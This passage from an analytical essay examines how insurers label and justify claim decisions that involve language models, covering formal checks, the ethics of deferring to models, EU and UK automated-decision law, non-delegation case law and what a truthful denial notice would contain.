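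| An earlier version | 2 | The verdict of last year's system |
| Obvious failures, such as a crash | 0 | A letter with no decision in it |

In 42 of the studies, the oracle reaches its verdict without any specification. This lets testers check undocumented programs, but leaves them with less to support the result if someone challenges it.

A strict mechanism can also apply a rule that comes from a weak source. In 65 of the studies, the model writes something that another mechanism then checks or runs, and the insurer's wrapper could work this way too. If a model translated "medically necessary" as "at least a 30% chance of changing the treatment", the solver would apply the 30% figure exactly, but the insurer could justify it only by saying that the model chose it.

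Mughal and Bilal's taxonomy covers only epistemic authority. They rank sources by the independent grounds they offer, not by measured error rates, and accept that a defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested program. They also count any description of intended behaviour as a specification if people can inspect it, even if the model wrote it. That is reasonable for software, but not for the insurer. People could inspect a model's written definition of "medically necessary", but the patient would not have agreed to it, and nobody with the power to change the policy would have adopted it.

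### The misrepresentation argument

One objection to checked verdicts is that their labels misrepresent where they came from. In full, the argument is:

1. The label on a checked verdict presents it as coming from the rules or from an official.
2. A language model in fact selected the verdict.
3. The check tested only part of what the verdict depends on.
4. People who rely on the verdict, or appeal against it, would act differently if they knew this.
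5. So the label misleads them.

This argument depends on premise 4, though people who make it may leave that premise unstated. A letter that omits which server ran the model misleads nobody, because nobody would act differently if they knew.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on whether the label indicates who chose the verdict, as "decided under our rules" does and "passed our date check" does not. A signature is harder to interpret. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates forming a judgement from authorising it, and notes that executives have long approved commitments based on other people's analysis. By that convention, a signature means only that the signatory authorised the letter. It means more if a law or contract promises that a particular person will make the decision, as UnitedHealth's coverage documents did when they named clinical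 staff and physicians.

Hill also describes how an honest signature can mislead. Suppose the model's output includes "referred for physiotherapy, attendance unconfirmed". A summary shortens this to "physiotherapy: yes", and the officer signs a letter stating that the patient has tried physiotherapy. Hill calls this loss of doubts and assumptions "qualification attrition". It leaves a gap between the grounds the decision needs and those the signatory can see. Hill offers a theory without experiments, but it implies that an opaque model can leave a smaller gap than an explainable one if the officer receives the opaque model's test results and known weaknesses, while a summary of the explainable model's output omits the caveats.

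Premise 2 is false if the rules and facts allow only one verdict. It is also false if the system is designed so that rules decide the case, though the model still supplies facts. Handschuh and colleagues use a keyword to mark every rule that needs input from outside the engine, so an appeal body can see which facts came from a model. An accurate label for a verdict reached this way would be "Decided by our rules, from facts that a model read."

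Premise 3 is true of almost any verdict that includes a judgment condition. It can be hard to tell how much a check covers. The person who sorted financial rules for Rhodes separated those a fixed procedure could settle from those that needed judgment, with a middle category for rules that had a clear structure but ambiguous terms. But a partial check is not deceptive in itself, since a garage that tests only a car's brakes can truthfully certify the brakes.

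Premise 4 is most plausible for appeals. A patient who reads that a physician found the scan unnecessary will probably look for another physician to disagree. If the real problem was that the model missed the physiotherapy record on page 40, sending in that page would be quicker and cheaper. The appeal body might also defer to the verdict as a clinical judgment, even though no clinician had made it.

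The argument therefore works against some labels, but not against checked verdicts in general. An insurer can answer it by changing the label, unless a law or contract requires the original label to be true.

### When the origin of a verdict does not matter

Defenders of checked verdicts can reply that a verdict's origin is irrelevant if an independent check fully justifies it. A mathematician may find a proof in a dream, and other mathematicians will accept it if every step is valid. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this as the difference between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Graders for *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions under rules, likewise assess a model's written justification and ignore its "unobserved internal reasoning". The justification must show how a rule applies as well as cite it.

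The reply is right if the check covers every condition of the verdict, the facts it uses come from somewhere other than the model, someone has confirmed that the encoded rules match the policy, and only one verdict could have passed. A check of the six-week condition can meet all four requirements. If the clinic enters the dates in a form and a program subtracts them, it makes no difference whether a model, an officer or a random process first proposed the answer.

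Medical necessity fails at least the last of these. Suppose a model decides 200 requests for scans, and a careful clinician could defend either verdict in each. Half come with a well-written doctor's letter and half with a clumsy one. The model approves 70 of the requests with well-written letters and 40 of those with clumsy ones. A reviewer could justify every verdict, yet about 30 more patients get scans because their doctors wrote better. No check on a single verdict would reveal this. A valid proof leaves no such room, because it rules out the opposite conclusion.

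Justifying a decision also doesn't give anyone the legal power to make it. A theorem is true no matter who proves it, but a denial, even a correct one, binds the patient only if whoever issued it had the right to.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

An officer with the legal power to decide still has to work out how much weight to give the model's answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two ways to treat AI systems that are reliable enough to count as epistemic authorities. Under preemptionism, the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons. Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which the user weighs the answer together with those reasons.

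Preemptionism rests on track records. If the model is right more often than the officer, then mixing in the officer's opinion seems likely only to add errors. Take the earlier figures, with the model wrong in 80 claims per 1,000 and officers in 120, and assume that their errors are independent and that there are only two possible verdicts. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

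(0.92 × 0.12) / (0.92 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.88) ≈ 0.61

An officer who knows nothing else about the disagreement should follow the model. But officers often know something else, such as that a clinic closed in March. Per 1,000 claims, the model would be right in about 110 disagreements and the officer in 70. If officers insisted on their own answer in 35 of the 70 and in only 11 of the 110, errors would fall from 80 to 80 − 35 + 11 = 56. Weighing the model's answer reduces errors only if officers can tell when they are right, and the insurer has to test whether they can.

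Lange's other objections to preemptionism concern its effects on users. They may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and they may lose the skills they would need to notice its mistakes. Lange therefore proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable.
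- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system has plausibly not considered.

This is closer to preemptionism than the name "total evidence" suggests, because in all other cases the user defers. The third situation needs more detail. If an officer who is right 88% of the time counts as comparable to a model that is right 92% of the time, the officer would no longer be expected to defer in any of the 180 disagreements, and Lange does not say whose verdict should then stand. The fourth situation is the most useful for claims work, because an officer can look for a particular document or fact that the model did not have. Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

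### European law on automated decisions

In the European Union, whether a person or a machine made the decision affects the patient's rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are stricter for health data. To automate decisions on scans, an insurer would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if the decisions were necessary for a contract.

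In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to use the word "solely" to avoid Article 22 by adding a signature. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation if it had decided nothing.

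By the same reasoning, a denial drafted by a software company's model could count as the decision if the insurer's officers nearly always sign it. Careful officers would also agree with a good model most of the time. But if the insurer's officers also signed wrong drafts planted to test them, the insurer would clearly be drawing strongly on the model.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome could be. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or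 court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

Because of the words "actually applied", an explanation from a formal wrapper would be incomplete if it quoted only the encoded rule when the model's finding on medical necessity had decided the claim. A rule engine can easily work out what would have changed the result, such as three more days of physiotherapy. With a bare model, the insurer would have to alter the file and run the model again.

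The EU has not yet changed Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, in its Digital Omnibus package, to state when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The member states' first compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept a more limited clarification that would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no change to this passage.

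The member states agreed their negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has settled its own. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this is likely in February 2027. The United Kingdom has already replaced its own version of Article 22, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version allows more automated decisions but keeps tight limits on those that use health data. It also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a signature from someone who has not read the decision should not count as involvement.

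The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that courts use to apply the law to facts, public bodies use to decide on benefits and healthcare, and lenders use to score borrowers. The list also includes health insurance pricing and risk assessment, but not explicitly claims. The Act would therefore probably cover a public insurer's decisions about scans, but might not cover a private insurer's. Companies must test high-risk systems, keep logs, and design them so that a competent person can override them. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, which a misleading label hides.

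Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Council adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. A system that only prepares material for somebody else's assessment can escape the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. This exemption might favour models that only read, but extracting facts about a patient's health to assess a claim may well be profiling.

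### Handing away the power to decide

Public bodies also face an older restriction. If a statute gives an official discretion, the official has to exercise it and cannot hand it to somebody else unless the statute allows this. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused to let an English company extract gravel from farmland because his policy was never to allow this if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision, even though the housing minister had issued it. A benefit office that refused every claim the model rejected could lose in court for the same reason.

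The official may still take advice and give it great weight. In Lange's terms, the law lets an official count a model's answer among the reasons for a decision but not let it replace them. The difference can be small. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a court struck down a council's condition that cinemas show only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors. A few years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, a court upheld a similar condition because the council had kept the power to allow a film the Board had not approved. A court might therefore accept reliance on a model if officials had the power to override it, even if they rarely did.

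Legislatures can also authorise automated decisions. German law lets public authorities fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. That second requirement is similar to the distinction between checkable conditions and judgment conditions. Australian social security law treats a decision by an approved computer program as the decision of the responsible official, which settles who holds the legal power but not whether the decision is right.

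Without such a provision, even a favourable verdict may have no legal effect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had received a letter, produced from a computer template, that appeared to cancel interest on a tax debt. The majority held that the taxpayer could not rely on the letter because it was not a decision, as no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching one. One judge dissented, arguing that the law should adapt to automated decisions.

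These rules usually don't cover private insurers, but insurance statutes such as SB 1120 and the insurers' promises to customers impose similar limits.

### A truthful notice

If the patient has sent in the physiotherapy record and a clinician then refuses the scan, a truthful notice would show where each finding came from.

| Condition | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pain for more than six weeks | Met: 56 days | A language model read the date in the doctor's letter, and a program counted the days |
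| Other treatment tried | Met: 45 days | A language model read the physiotherapy record, and a program compared its dates with our rule |
| Medically necessary | Not met | A named clinician read the whole file and judged that the scan was unlikely to change the treatment |

The notice would name the insurer as the decider and give the third finding as the reason for the denial. It would quote the passages behind each finding, define "medically necessary" as the clinician used it, and describe the evidence that could change the result. It would state whether the clinician had seen a model's recommendation first, what the formal check had tested, and how often independent reviewers had found similar denials wrong. It would also explain how to reach a person and how to appeal.

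If an insurer denies a claim over a document, the notice should tell the patient whether the record is missing or contradictory, so the patient knows whether to send a record or correct one. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) includes instructions that require a model to choose exactly one basis for each item on a medical bill, with separate codes for a contradiction and a missing detail.

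The letter must also match the decision. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Selects, Rules Write", the rules insert passages and values word for word and the model writes only the text around them. Their software can also check that a reply contains a required word, such as "denied".

If the clinician had only signed the model's draft, the last row of the table would have to read: "A language model judged that the scan was not necessary, and a clinician approved the letter without reading the file." A California insurer that sent this notice would be admitting to something that was probably illegal.
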